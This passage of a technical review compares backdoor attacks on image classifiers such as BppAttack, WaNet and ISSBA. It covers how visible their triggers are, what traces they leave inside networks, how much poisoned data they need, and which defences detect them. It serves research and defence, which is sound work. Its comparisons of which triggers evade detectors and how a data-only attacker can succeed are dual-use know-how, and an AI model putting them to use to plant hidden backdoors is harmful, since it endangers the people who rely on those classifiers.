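| SSIM | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| LPIPS | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| Largest change (relative to picture size) | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.38 |

The formulas measure the difference between two pictures, and they predict fairly well whether people can spot that difference. They are much worse at predicting whether a picture looks suspicious when people see it without the original. *3S-Attack* describes SSIM as closer to human perception than PSNR, but these results show no clear advantage for SSIM.

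The agreement was strong among attacks that add faint noise to the whole picture, but weak within the other groups, including whole-picture transformations. A good score is therefore least informative for the kind of trigger that WaNet and BppAttack use.

### Ten attacks measured in the same way

In *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints*, Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues (2026) compared ten attacks across four datasets (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet and Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet) and three network designs. They looked for traces of a backdoor in the images, the network's internal features and its parameters. They did not repeat the image measurements for each network because those measurements depend almost entirely on the trigger.

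They calculated ten measures of how much each trigger changes a picture. Within each dataset, they ranked the attacks on each measure, turned the ranks into percentiles and averaged them into a combined score. A lower score means the trigger changes the picture less. The table shows six of the ten attacks.

| Attack | Trigger | PSNR on CIFAR-10 | LPIPS on CIFAR-10 | Combined score, all four datasets |
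|---|---|---|---|---|
| BppAttack | Colour rounding | 40.5 dB | 0.00019 | 0.15 |
| DFBA | Patch | 25.3 dB | 0.0017 | 0.27 |
| WaNet | Warping | 31.5 dB | 0.0043 | 0.31 |
| BadNets | Patch | 25.8 dB | 0.0044 | 0.37 |
| Blend | Blended picture | 21.0 dB | 0.048 | 0.62 |
| DFST | Sunset style | 14.0 dB | 0.165 | 0.86 |

BppAttack changes the images least. On CIFAR-10, its PSNR is 9 dB higher than WaNet's, which corresponds to an MSE one-eighth as large, and its LPIPS is about 22 times smaller. It still ranked first when Tajalli and colleagues excluded configurations with an attack success rate below 60%, and when they raised that cutoff to 80%.

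Tajalli and colleagues probably measured BppAttack without dithering. Their 40.5 dB is closer to the 40.6 dB expected from plain rounding than to the 39.4 dB expected with dithering. On the other three datasets, BppAttack's largest change is 0.0196 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 5 units out of 255, while dithering can move a pixel by up to 8 units. The dithered trigger would still change images far less than WaNet does.

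The measures give conflicting results on real pictures, as they did on the grey example. On Tiny ImageNet, WaNet and the BadNets patch have nearly the same PSNR, at 26.6 and 26.5 dB. The patch's largest change is about twice WaNet's, yet its SSIM is better, at 0.96 against 0.93. On Imagenette, SSIM is nearly the same for all three kinds of trigger, at 0.981 for the patch and warping and 0.983 for rounding.

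For some attacks, measured visibility also depends on which images the researchers test. Narcissus, a clean-label attack, uses a weaker trigger in the training images than in the images that later activate the backdoor. On CIFAR-10, its PSNR is 24.2 dB for the training images and 14.9 dB for the activating images. Reporting only the training figure would make the trigger seem much harder to see than it is when the attacker uses the backdoor.

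Choosing a cut-off for LPIPS is no easier. Abad and colleagues describe values below 0.29 as well within the limit for an imperceptible change. By that standard, the change in DFST's sunset images on CIFAR-10, which have an LPIPS of 0.165, would count as imperceptible, although it alters the lighting of the whole scene.

The combined score has a similar problem, because it ranks DFBA, which edits a finished network to respond to a small patch, ahead of warping. In both tests with traffic signs, people made far more mistakes about warping than about patches. A patch leaves most of the picture unchanged, which improves its score on several of the ten measures, but people can still notice it. Tajalli and colleagues themselves call such measures imperfect substitutes for human perception. BppAttack's first place is more convincing than the rest of the ranking because the test with people supports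 it, at least for small traffic signs.

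## Does an invisible trigger leave traces inside the model?

An invisible trigger usually leaves traces inside the model. BppAttack changes images less than the other nine attacks that Tajalli and colleagues compared, yet on CIFAR-100 it scores highest on their combined measure of traces in the parameters. Some attacks leave much fainter traces, and a backdoor that hardly works leaves almost none. A network with very faint traces can therefore contain either a well-hidden backdoor or one that hardly works.

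### Features and channels

A convolutional network such as ResNet18 processes a picture in layers, each with many channels. Each channel slides a small set of weights over the previous layer's output to produce a grid of numbers, which are high where a certain pattern occurs. Early channels tend to respond to edges and patches of colour, and later ones to larger patterns such as fur or wheels. ResNet18's last convolutional layer has 512 channels. The network averages each channel's grid into one number, and these 512 numbers are the picture's features. The final layer computes each class score as a weighted sum of them.

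Two pictures can get the same score from different features. Suppose there are only two features, one for bird shapes and one for the trigger, and both have a weight of 1 for "chicken". A clean chicken picture with features (6, 0) and a triggered dog picture with features (0, 6) both score 6, although their features are 8.5 apart. Cross-entropy depends only on the scores, so minimizing it doesn't require the features of the two pictures to be close together. The pictures that the network labels "chicken" can therefore form two clusters in feature space.

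### Measuring the clusters

The silhouette score measures how clearly two groups separate. For each picture, a is the average distance to the other members of its own group, and b is the average distance to the members of the other group:

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

The score for the whole set is the average of s. It is close to 1 for two tight, distant clusters and zero or below for groups that mix. Suppose a single feature has values of 1 and 3 for clean pictures and 8 and 10 for triggered ones. For the picture at 8, a is 2 and b is 6, so s is 0.67. The average over all four pictures is 0.71. If the clean pictures are instead at 1 and 9 and the triggered ones at 3 and 11, the average is −0.38.

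The Wasserstein distance measures how far one group would have to move to coincide with the other. With one feature and groups of equal size, it is enough to sort both groups, pair them off and average the gaps. In the separated example the gaps are 7 and 7, so the distance is 7. In the mixed example it is 2. With 512 features, the sliced version projects both groups onto a number of lines, does this calculation on each line and averages the results:

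SW(A, B) = (1/K) · Σ_k W(θ_k · A, θ_k · B)

Here θ_k is the direction of line k. Tajalli and colleagues use directions that help to tell the classes apart.

### Measuring the channels

Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness*, introduced two measures for single channels. Trigger-activated change (TAC) is the average distance between a channel's output for a clean picture and for the same picture with the trigger:

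TAC_k = average over x of ‖F_k(x) − F_k(T(x))‖

If a channel's grid changes from (1, 0, 2, 1) to (4, 4, 2, 1), the difference is (3, 4, 0, 0), whose length is 5. If the difference for another picture has length 3, the TAC over the two pictures is the average, 4.

The other measure uses no images. It is an upper bound on the channel's Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which the channel can magnify a change in the network's input. Computing this constant exactly is impractical for a channel deep in a network, but multiplying the largest magnification of each earlier layer by that of the channel's own weights gives an upper bound. If two earlier layers can magnify a change by at most 2 and 1.5, and the channel's weights are (3, 4), with a length of 5, the bound is 2 × 1.5 × 5 = 15. In a ResNet18 with a BadNets backdoor, Zheng and colleagues found that most channels with an extreme TAC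 also had an unusually high bound.

The bound can be far above the true value. *BAN* (2024), a paper on another detection method, states that estimates of Lipschitz constants are usually too high. It also criticizes Zheng and colleagues for not thoroughly discussing how the constant of one channel relates to that of the whole network.

Tajalli and colleagues combine the two measures, because a channel can have a high bound without responding to the trigger. For each channel j of the last convolutional layer, they compute

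R_j = TAC_j in the backdoored network / TAC_j in a clean network
TUP_j = R_j · bound_j

and average the result over the channels. If the trigger changes a channel by 12 in the backdoored network and by 3 in the clean one, and its bound is 5, the product is 20. A channel with a bound of 15 that changes equally in both networks gets only 15.

Zheng and colleagues describe the bound as an estimate of the channel's effect on the final answer, but in their formula it limits only how strongly the channel can react to the picture. The formula includes none of the later weights that carry the channel's output to the class scores. A high product is therefore better evidence that a channel is unusually sensitive to the trigger than that it decides the label.

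### What rounding and warping leave behind

The table gives results for ResNet18 on CIFAR-100. The poisoning rate was 5%, except for Grond, which poisoned 0.7%, and DFBA, which edits a trained network instead of poisoning data. Grond is a clean-label attack whose training procedure is designed to limit overly sensitive channels. For each network, Tajalli and colleagues report the highest TAC and the highest bound they found, but the average product.

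| Attack | Trigger | ASR | Silhouette score | TAC | Channel bound | Product (TUP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BppAttack | Colour rounding | 99.9% | 0.527 | 16.3 | 8.76 | 52.4 |
| BadNets | Patch | 100% | 0.511 | 7.3 | 4.64 | 27.7 |
| WaNet | Warping | 99.8% | 0.492 | 20.9 | 6.52 | 25.4 |
| DFBA | Patch | 100% | Undefined | 413 | 17.7 | 10.6 |
| DFST | Sunset style | 100% | 0.509 | 11.9 | 4.28 | 8.91 |
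| Grond | Faint computed pattern | 58.7% | 0.233 | 6.0 | 3.78 | 8.86 |

BppAttack has the highest product at these poisoning rates. The only higher score was 56.1, from its own run at 0.3%. Grond's 8.86 is a poor benchmark because its backdoor failed on two in five pictures. DFST, with a product of 8.91, is a better comparison because it worked every time, although it changes pictures more than almost any other attack in the study.

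The formula favours DFST here because the ratio R divides by how much the trigger changes a clean network's activations. DFST's sunset filter changes them greatly, which lowers its score, while BppAttack's rounding to 32 levels hardly changes them. Tajalli and colleagues chose the ratio so that a large change to the picture would not by itself count as a trace in the parameters, but this choice also raises the score of the faintest triggers.

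BppAttack still stands out on the measures that don't use this ratio. Its channel bound is 8.76, compared with 4.92 for a clean network, and its TAC is more than twice that of the visible patch. WaNet's TAC is even higher. On Imagenette, which has larger images, the TAC was 64.0 for WaNet, 59.2 for BppAttack and 15.3 for the patch.

One likely reason is that a faint trigger needs more amplification. By the definition of the Lipschitz constant L,

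L ≥ (change in the output) / (change in the picture)

so halving the size of the trigger doubles the sensitivity needed for the same effect. On a scale from 0 to 1 per pixel value, the total (Euclidean) change to a CIFAR-100 picture is 0.52 for BppAttack, 1.64 for WaNet, 2.91 for the patch and 11.3 for DFST. Dividing each TAC by this size gives about 31, 13, 2.5 and 1.1. Per unit of change in the picture, BppAttack's most responsive channel therefore reacts about 30 times as strongly as DFST's.

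Traces are therefore likely but not inevitable. An adversarial perturbation of similar size can change even a clean network's prediction, so a backdoor might use sensitivity that was already there. Grond also shows that training can keep the channels' sensitivity low. On CIFAR-10, it reached an attack success rate of 92.9% with a product of 1.87, compared with products of 21.0 for BppAttack and 9.30 for WaNet.

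BppAttack's triggered pictures also form about as distinct a cluster in the model's features as pictures with a patch do, with silhouette scores of 0.500 and 0.507 respectively on CIFAR-10. This is surprising, because the contrastive loss that Wang and colleagues describe should pull triggered pictures towards clean pictures of the target class. Tajalli and colleagues used BackdoorBench's version of the attack, so the result may not apply to the original training procedure.

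WaNet has a lower silhouette score on CIFAR-10, at 0.382, but its pictures are not necessarily better hidden. They split into subgroups by their original class, and a group in several pieces has a low silhouette score even if no piece overlaps with the clean pictures. Tajalli and colleagues therefore also compare each subgroup with the clean pictures of the target class:

overlap = (spread of the subgroup + spread of the target class) / distance between their centres

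The score is an average over the original classes, and a higher value means more overlap. BppAttack scores 0.640 and WaNet 0.641, so the apparent advantage of warping disappears.

These figures depend on the researchers' choice to reduce the 512 features to two with t-SNE before computing both cluster scores. This method keeps neighbours close but distorts larger distances. When the researchers computed the overlap score from the original features instead, the ranking of the attacks correlated only moderately with the t-SNE ranking on CIFAR-10 (0.52) and CIFAR-100 (0.53).

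The choice of layer matters as much for the channels. DFBA puts its backdoor into a single channel per layer, which gives it a TAC of 413 but a product of only 10.6. If one channel out of 512 scored 1,000 and all the others 8, the average would be only 9.9. An attack can therefore look inconspicuous because averaging diluted its trace or because nobody measured the layer containing it.

### Do quiet pictures go with loud networks?

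BppAttack suggests a trade-off between hiding the trigger in the picture and hiding it in the network. To test this more widely, Tajalli and colleagues correlated their measures across 76 trained ResNet18 networks, with up to two poisoning rates for each attack and dataset. They adjusted every measure so that a higher value meant a larger trace, then averaged the rank correlations between each pair of categories.

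| Measures compared | All 76 networks | 95% interval | 61 networks with ASR of at least 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image with image | +0.66 | +0.43 to +0.80 | +0.69 |
| Feature with feature | +0.57 | +0.42 to +0.65 | +0.44 |
| Parameter with parameter | +0.27 | −0.04 to +0.52 | +0.24 |
| Image with feature | −0.11 | −0.41 to +0.24 | −0.11 |
| Image with parameter | −0.24 | −0.41 to +0.07 | −0.32 |
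| Feature with parameter | +0.35 | +0.20 to +0.49 | +0.29 |

We can most safely conclude that a small change to the picture is not evidence of a small trace in the network. There is less support for the stronger claim that fainter triggers generally leave larger traces in the parameters. The correlation of −0.24 is weak, and its interval includes zero. The interval is wide because the 76 networks come from only ten attacks, and networks with the same trigger are not independent. Tajalli and colleagues allowed for this by resampling whole attacks.

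Of the links between the picture and the parameters, the one between the total change in pixel values and the product is clearly negative, with an interval from −0.80 to −0.47. Part of this link probably comes from the formula for the product, which divides by a clean network's response to the trigger, and that response tends to grow with the change to the picture.

Some of the agreement within categories is also by construction. PSNR, for instance, is another way of writing the MSE, and the product contains both of the other parameter measures. Removing PSNR, the product and the overlap score shrinks the gap between the average correlation within categories and across them from 0.50 to 0.35, though its interval still excludes zero. The correlation between TAC and the channel bound is only 0.05, so two papers could both call an attack "stealthy in the parameters" based on almost unrelated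 measurements.

### A failed backdoor also looks quiet

If the network never learned the trigger, triggered pictures get nearly the same features as clean ones, and no channel needs to respond to the trigger. Every measure that depends on such a response is then reassuringly low. Comparing BppAttack at two poisoning rates shows how large this effect can be.

| Dataset | Poisoning rate | ASR | Sliced-Wasserstein distance | TAC | Product (TUP) |
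|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny ImageNet | 5% | 98.4% | 1.36 | 32.4 | 34.3 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 0.3% | 4.7% | 0.049 | 10.6 | 3.6 |
| Imagenette | 5% | 73.6% | 1.34 | 59.2 | 13.9 |
| Imagenette | 0.3% | 1.0% | 0.040 | 0.39 | 1.6 |

BppAttack looks far stealthier in the last three columns when fewer pictures are poisoned because there was hardly a backdoor left to find. The same thing can happen by chance. When Tajalli and colleagues trained WaNet on CIFAR-10 with five random seeds, the ASR ranged from 63.6% to 99.8%, and the two weakest backdoors had products of 5.5 and 6.6, compared with 8.9 to 9.6 for the other three.

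The silhouette score is less affected. In the failed run on Tiny ImageNet it was still 0.347, against 0.433 in the successful one. The researchers calculate the silhouette score from the poisoned training pictures but the Wasserstein distance from test pictures. The network may have memorised the few mislabelled training pictures without learning a trigger that works on new ones.

Tajalli and colleagues repeated their rankings without networks below a 60% attack success rate, which removed 15 of the 76, and then without those below 80%, which removed 25. Grond still left the smallest trace in the parameters, and Adap-Patch, a patch attack designed to make triggered pictures mix with clean ones, still left the smallest in the features. The correlation between image and parameter measures moved from −0.24 to −0.32 at the 60% threshold, so failed backdoors did not cause the disagreement. The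 correlation between feature and parameter measures fell from 0.35 to 0.29, which suggests that a little of that agreement had come from failed attacks leaving little trace in either.

Filtering at the 80% threshold left only one of eight networks each for Grond and Adap-Patch, so Tajalli and colleagues trained 14 more networks with each attack in the same setting. All 15 Grond networks had a smaller product, and all 15 Adap-Patch networks a lower silhouette score, than any of 28 networks with BadNets, blend, WaNet or BppAttack backdoors. A working backdoor can therefore leave small traces, although in this study the networks with the smallest traces generally had a lower ASR.

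### A direction inside vision transformers

The channel measures apply only to convolutional networks, and all the parameter results for BppAttack and WaNet come from ResNet18. Vision transformers cut the image into square patches and represent each as a list of numbers called a token. A separate class token gathers information from the others, and the network uses it to classify the image. Tajalli and colleagues trained a small transformer on CIFAR-10, but WaNet reached an ASR of only 22.1% and BppAttack 3.5%, so the weak traces they found in it are little evidence that the attacks are stealthy.

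Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, studied larger transformers from BackdoorBench's collection, in which both attacks work. They passed pairs of clean and triggered pictures through a network and averaged the difference at each layer l:

r = average of (activations of T(x) − activations of x)

If the network represents the trigger in much the same way in every picture, r points in the direction that represents "trigger present". To test whether this direction causes the behaviour, the researchers added r to the activations of clean pictures. Across 33 networks whose backdoors worked at least 90% of the time, this caused 93.7% of clean pictures to be classified as the target class. Subtracting r from the activations of triggered pictures restored the correct label for 53.8% of them.

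They also removed the direction from the weights. With r scaled to length 1, each weight matrix W that writes to the tokens becomes

W_new = W − r rᵀ W

This deletes the part of the layer's output that points along r. If r is (0.6, 0.8) and the layer would have produced (5, 0), that part is (1.8, 2.4), and subtracting it leaves (3.2, −2.4). The average ASR fell from 97.7% to 6.7%, while accuracy on clean pictures fell only from 82.8% to 82.0%. For BppAttack on CIFAR-100 with 5% poisoning, the ASR fell from 98.2% to zero. So a trigger whose residual differs in every picture can depend on a single direction inside the network.

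However, the direction that Karayalçin and colleagues removed probably represents the target class itself as well as the trigger. They also list a recall figure, apparently the share of clean target-class pictures that the network still recognises. After the removal, it dropped from 73% to 38% in the same BppAttack network and from 75% to 14% in the corresponding WaNet network. The target is only one class in a hundred, so this damage barely affects overall accuracy.

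Fixed and image-dependent triggers also behave differently across layers. For a patch or a blend, adding r to all tokens activates the backdoor from the earliest layers, because the pattern is always in the same place. A fixed r is less effective in those layers for WaNet and BppAttack, although their triggers reach the class token in earlier layers than fixed patterns do. Karayalçin and colleagues suggest that this is because a slight warp or rounding can be detected from each token alone, whereas detecting a fixed pattern depends on particular positions.

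They used PGD, which searches for small misleading changes, to alter each pixel value in clean pictures by up to 8 units out of 255, about as much as dithering can. A BppAttack network trained on CIFAR-100 with 10% poisoning then assigned 41% of the altered pictures to the target class, one of 100 classes, compared with 4% for WaNet. Halfway through the BppAttack network, these changes pointed largely along the backdoor direction, with an average cosine similarity of 0.84 (1 means the same direction and 0 an unrelated one). The adversarial training in Wang and colleagues' BppAttack should teach a network to ignore such changes, so it either did not carry over to this version of the attack or did not work well.

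### Traces that need no trigger

Most of these measurements are useful to researchers but not to a defender who has just downloaded a network. The backdoor direction, TAC and the Wasserstein distance all require the trigger. The silhouette score requires the poisoned training pictures, and the product also requires a clean network trained on the same data. Of Tajalli and colleagues' measures, only the channel bound can be computed from the weights alone, and it is among the least stable. It varied by about 17% between training seeds, and its ranking of four attacks changed from seed to seed, while the product's ranking stayed the same.

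There is nevertheless evidence that transformation triggers leave traces in the weights. Zheng and colleagues disabled the channels with the highest bounds in a WaNet network, which cut the ASR from 99.67% to 0.56%. In transformers, Karayalçin and colleagues looked for a class whose final weights align unusually strongly with the weights of the early layers. This method identified the target class for WaNet and BppAttack but missed patch triggers entirely, even though patches are easier to see.

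Kalogeropoulos, Bouritsas and Panagakis (2026), in *Hierarchical Graph Metanetworks*, trained a detector that takes a network's weights as input. They used 200 ResNet18 networks with a WaNet backdoor, along with clean ones. The detector's AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random backdoored network above a random clean one, was 1.000. A much simpler detector that used only summary statistics of each layer reached 0.997, so detecting the trace doesn't require a complex detector. But both detectors had learned from other WaNet networks, so a defender would first need examples of networks backdoored with the same attack.

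## How much time, poisoned data and access does an attack need?

An attacker needs computing time to make the triggered pictures and train the classifier, enough poisoned data, and some access to the victim's training. Reducing one of these requirements often increases another. For example, BppAttack needs little extra computing but full control of training, while ISSBA, which hides a message in each picture, needs no control of training but takes hours of extra computing.

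### A formula against a second network

Wang and colleagues compared the two attacks on a 200-class subset of ImageNet, using ResNet18.

| Network | Extra time | BA | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| No backdoor | None | 85.83% | Not applicable |
| ISSBA | 450 minutes | 85.51% | 99.54% |
| BppAttack | 78 minutes | 85.76% | 99.78% |

The ASRs differ by about 24 pictures in 10,000, so the only difference that matters here is time.

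Rounding a colour value takes a few arithmetic operations and no training. An attacker using ISSBA has to train an encoder and a decoder before poisoning any pictures. Li and colleagues did this in 140,000 steps of 16 pictures each, or 2.24 million pictures. They then trained the classifier for at most 30 passes over 100,000 pictures, or 3 million pictures. By this count, preparing the trigger took almost as much training as the classifier did.

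Most of BppAttack's 78 extra minutes probably go on contrastive adversarial training, which has to search for misleading changes, rather than on the rounding. Wang and colleagues put the attack's overhead at 19.04% of standard training time. If that figure applies to this dataset, standard training took about 410 minutes, and the totals are 488 minutes for BppAttack and 860 for ISSBA. ISSBA would then take less than twice as long overall, even though it adds almost six times as much training time.

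### What the time comparison leaves out

The comparison counts only the minutes each attack adds to standard training, but the attacker's total also depends on who covers that training. ISSBA is a data-only attack, so the victim carries out the 410 minutes of standard training. The attacker spends 483 minutes training the encoder and running it on 10,000 pictures. Running it accounts for 33 of those minutes, at 0.2 seconds per picture. A BppAttack attacker who trains the network at their own expense needs 488 minutes, including standard training. The two totals are practically equal, so BppAttack's fixed formula gives the attacker an advantage only if someone else covers the standard training, as when a customer pays a cloud provider for it.

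The encoder works on other datasets with pictures of the same size, so its owner could reuse it in a second attack to poison another 10,000 pictures in 33 minutes. By contrast, BppAttack adds its overhead again for every network.

These figures are rough. Wang and colleagues do not name their hardware, and their 450 minutes is very close to the 455 minutes that Li and colleagues reported for their encoder. If Wang and colleagues took the number from that report, the two times come from different computers.

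The BppAttack paper gives no training time for WaNet, its main baseline in every other test. WaNet may well be faster than BppAttack, because its warping also uses a fixed formula and its negative examples need only random shifts, with no search. BppAttack's measured time saving is only over attacks that train a second network.

### Injection rate and poisoning rate

A poisoning rate of "5%" can mean different amounts of poisoned data in different papers. In *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, Zhao and Wressnegger (2025) use the rate as a share of a fixed dataset. The attacker alters some of the images once, and the victim trains on those same altered images in every pass.

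Wang and colleagues use an "injection rate" instead. Their training alternates between clean and triggered pictures, and the injection rate is the fraction of the optimisation that uses triggered ones. It does not measure how many different pictures carry the trigger.

An attacker who controls training can show the network the trigger on far more pictures than one who only poisons stored data. At 0.3% of a dataset of 50,000, poisoning the stored data alters 150 pictures. An attacker who controls training can pick another 150 at random in every pass. After 200 passes, the chance that a given picture has carried the trigger at least once is 1 − 0.997^200, or 45%, so the network has seen the trigger on about 22,600 different pictures. It has also seen most of those pictures without the trigger and with their true labels, which should make the trigger easier to isolate.

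Negative examples widen the gap further because the poisoning rate usually doesn't count them. WaNet's standard poisoning rate of 10% comes with another 20% of negative examples, so the attacker alters 30% of the data. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) found that WaNet's benign accuracy dropped once the poisoning rate exceeded 30%. At a rate of 50%, only 30% of the pictures were unaltered.

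### How the success rate depends on the data

In Wang and colleagues' test on CIFAR-10, the attack success rate (ASR) was low at small injection rates and rose as the rate increased. Benign accuracy (BA) stayed stable between 2.5% and 30%. They conclude that at small rates the network is not trained enough on the trigger to learn it.

The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) that Tajalli and colleagues measured for four attacks on ResNet18. For WaNet and BppAttack on CIFAR-10, they used 2% as the lower poisoning rate because networks have trouble learning such faint triggers from less poisoned data.

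| Trigger | CIFAR-10, 5% | CIFAR-10, lower rate | CIFAR-100, 0.3% | Tiny ImageNet, 0.3% | Imagenette, 0.3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch (BadNets) | 100% | 100% (at 0.3%) | 99.8% | 94.04% | 86.7% |
| Blend | 99.8% | 94.8% (at 0.3%) | 88.6% | 84.22% | 73.5% |
| Warping (WaNet) | 98.5% | 95.3% (at 2%) | 91.7% | 87.94% | 61.0% |
| Colour rounding (BppAttack) | 99.8% | 69.5% (at 2%) | 88.0% | 4.72% | 1.02% |

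With 5% of the data poisoned on CIFAR-10, the four triggers perform almost equally well. With less poisoned data, BppAttack's performance drops the most, and it fails completely on two datasets. The patch needs far fewer poisoned images than rounding, so one drawback of an invisible trigger is that it needs more poisoned data.

These figures probably make WaNet and BppAttack look more effective as data-only attacks than they are. For those two, Tajalli and colleagues poisoned each training batch separately, so the percentages are closer to injection rates. Poisoning the same percentage of a stored dataset could involve far fewer different pictures.

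Imagenette has about 9,500 training pictures, so 0.3% is fewer than 30 pictures per pass, which may be too few for a faint trigger. That doesn't explain the result on Tiny ImageNet, where 0.3% is 300 pictures. Oddly, BppAttack also did better with 0.3% of CIFAR-100 than with 2% of CIFAR-10. The size of the target class doesn't seem to explain this. Triggered pictures might matter more in CIFAR-100 because it has only 500 clean pictures per class, but Tiny ImageNet also has 500 per class, and the attack failed there.

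Chance may play a part. When Tajalli and colleagues repeated BppAttack with five random seeds at a 5% poisoning rate on CIFAR-10, the ASR varied by less than half a percentage point. They did not repeat the runs at low rates, where I expect it to vary far more.

The choice of pictures to poison also matters when only a few are poisoned. Wu and colleagues compared four ways of choosing them, using BadNets, the blend, ISSBA and a low-frequency attack. With 10% poisoned, most methods gave similar results. With 1%, the two methods that generally worked best were picking at random and picking pictures that a clean model could not clearly assign to one of two classes. Wu and colleagues consider finding a method that reliably beats random choice an open problem.

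### The victim's network

Unlike an attacker who trains the network, one who only supplies data usually doesn't know the network's design, and so risks choosing a trigger that fails on it. In Wang and colleagues' own tests, BppAttack had an ASR of nearly 100% on four further convolutional networks. But Tajalli and colleagues, who poisoned 5% of CIFAR-10, got very different results on two other designs.

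| Trigger | ResNet18 | VGG16 | ViT-Small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch (BadNets) | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Blend | 99.8% | 99.66% | 98.96% |
| Warping (WaNet) | 98.5% | 99.40% | 22.12% |
| Colour rounding (BppAttack) | 99.8% | 59.52% | 3.47% |

ViT-Small, a small vision transformer, misclassified about a fifth of clean pictures. If those mistakes were spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, about 2% of pictures would land in the target class without a backdoor. BppAttack's 3.47% is only slightly higher.

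Nobody has established why. For VGG16, the reason may be that it lacks shortcut connections, since Wu and colleagues suspect that these connections amplify a trigger's signal. They fed networks equal numbers of clean and triggered pictures and found the pictures that activated each neuron most strongly. For each layer, they then recorded the highest share of triggered pictures that any neuron had among its top pictures. In VGG19-BN, a close relative of VGG16, this share was sometimes low even in the last layers. However, it would also be low in a network that had failed to learn the trigger for any other reason. Missing shortcuts alone cannot explain the failure, because WaNet reached 99.40% on VGG16 and ISSBA reached 98.6% on a VGG16 trained on ImageNet pictures.

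For the transformer, a more likely explanation is how it was trained. Tajalli and colleagues trained ViT-Small from scratch on CIFAR-10, and its clean accuracy was only 80.62%. In *Defending Backdoor Attacks on Vision Transformer via Patch Processing*, Doan, Lao and colleagues (2022) started with transformers pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a much larger dataset, and then trained them on poisoned data. In their tests, WaNet's ASR was at least 98.27% on two kinds of transformer and three datasets. BppAttack also worked on larger transformers in Karayalçin and colleagues' study.

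So transformers do not inherently resist these triggers. My guess is that a small transformer trained on 50,000 images never learns to pick up fine detail well, and misses faint triggers first. Training the same ViT-Small with and without pretraining, with everything else unchanged, would test this.

The blend covers the whole picture and still reached 98.96% on ViT-Small, which suggests that transformers have trouble with faint triggers rather than with widely spread ones. However, *PASTA* (2026), a paper on attacking transformers, cites earlier work in which patches were more effective than blends against them, which might suggest that spread is a problem too.

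### What someone who only contributes data can do

Nguyen and Tran designed WaNet for an attacker who controls training, but that control is largely a convenience. They generate the warped and jittered pictures during training, and someone who only contributes data could instead add both kinds to the dataset beforehand, with the appropriate labels.

Several teams have since used WaNet as a data-only attack. Doan and colleagues assumed an attacker who cannot change the training, and poisoned less than 10% of the pictures. Kalogeropoulos and colleagues warped and relabelled 5% to 50% of the training pictures, then trained as usual. Warping is therefore feasible for someone who only contributes data, at least with small pictures. With larger pictures, the gentle version of the warp failed in a data-only test on 30 ImageNet classes.

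BppAttack is weakened more when the attacker doesn't control training. Its adversarial examples depend on the classifier's current parameters, which an attacker who only contributes data cannot see, and the victim chooses the loss. A classifier can partly learn the rounding trigger through ordinary training, as the experiment on compressed datasets showed, but that took a large share of the data, one fifth.

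Other triggers have worked with poisoned data alone. The table lists the shares that researchers tested, and smaller ones might also have worked.

| Trigger | Dataset | Poisoned share | Poisoned pictures | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation by 45°, stop signs only | GTSRB | 0.05% | About 20 | 90.00% |
| JPEG at quality 30 | CIFAR-10 | 0.1% | 50 | Close to 100% |
| Hidden message (ISSBA) | 200 ImageNet classes | 2% | 2,000 | Above 95% |
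| Searched colour shift | CIFAR-10 | 5% | 2,500 | 97.55% |
| Added frequencies (FTrojan) | CIFAR-10 | 5% | 2,500 | 99.97% |

The JPEG attack and FTrojan also depend on the dataset's host not compressing everything before training.

The number of poisoned pictures matters as much as the percentage. An attacker who can add 2,000 pictures to a collection of 100,000, making up 2% of it, can choose from several faint triggers. In a collection of ten million, the same percentage would be 200,000 pictures. An attacker who can add only a few dozen is mostly limited to visible changes, such as a tilted sign or a pair of purple sunglasses.

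## Which defences detect or remove these backdoors?

Most early defences look for a small patch, and they missed WaNet and BppAttack in tests reported in the papers that introduced those attacks. Later methods detect or disable many whole-image backdoors, but often reduce the classifier's accuracy. A defender's options depend on whether they have the training data, the trained model or only the images to be classified. Of the 32 defences in their benchmark, Wu and colleagues list five as applied before training, three during training, 18 after training and six during classification.

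### Checking the training data

Spectral Signatures (2018) assumes that poisoned pictures stand out from the other training pictures with the same label. It passes all the pictures labelled "airplane", for example, through a trained network and finds the direction in which their features vary most. It then scores each picture by its distance from the average along that direction, and the defender discards the highest-scoring pictures. A patch often adds one strong feature to every poisoned picture, so this direction points from the clean pictures to the poisoned ones.

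A trigger can separate poisoned pictures from clean ones without causing the largest variation. Suppose the network has only two features. The first has a standard deviation of 5, because airplanes look different from one another. The second has a standard deviation of 1 within each group, but the poisoned tenth of the pictures averages 3 units higher. The variance is 25 for the first feature and 1 + 0.1 × 0.9 × 3² = 1.81 for the second. The method therefore scores pictures by the first feature, which doesn't separate the groups. SPECTRE, a later method, rescales the features by the estimated spread of the clean pictures. This reduces the first variance to 1 and leaves the second at 1.81, so SPECTRE would choose the useful feature.

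Nguyen and Tran tried Spectral Signatures on 5,000 clean CIFAR-10 pictures and 1,172 warped by WaNet, and the scores of the two groups overlapped completely. They suggest that a few neurons dominate older backdoors but not WaNet. Wang and colleagues' BppAttack also evaded the method, in a test with 900 clean pictures and 100 rounded ones. Tajalli and colleagues found that BppAttack's pictures form about as distinct a cluster as patched ones, so evading Spectral Signatures doesn't show that the features of clean and poisoned pictures mix.

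Both teams point out that this defence doesn't apply to their attacks, because a customer who receives a finished network never sees the poisoned images. The defence is more relevant when someone uses warping to poison a public dataset. The dataset's host can then also compress all the images, which badly damages faint triggers.

### Searching a model for a patch

Someone who downloads a network has its weights and usually some clean pictures. Neural Cleanse (2019) assumes that the same small patch sends every picture to the target class. For each class t, it searches for the mask m and pattern p that minimise

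average of L( f(m·p + (1 − m)·x), t ) + λ · (size of m)

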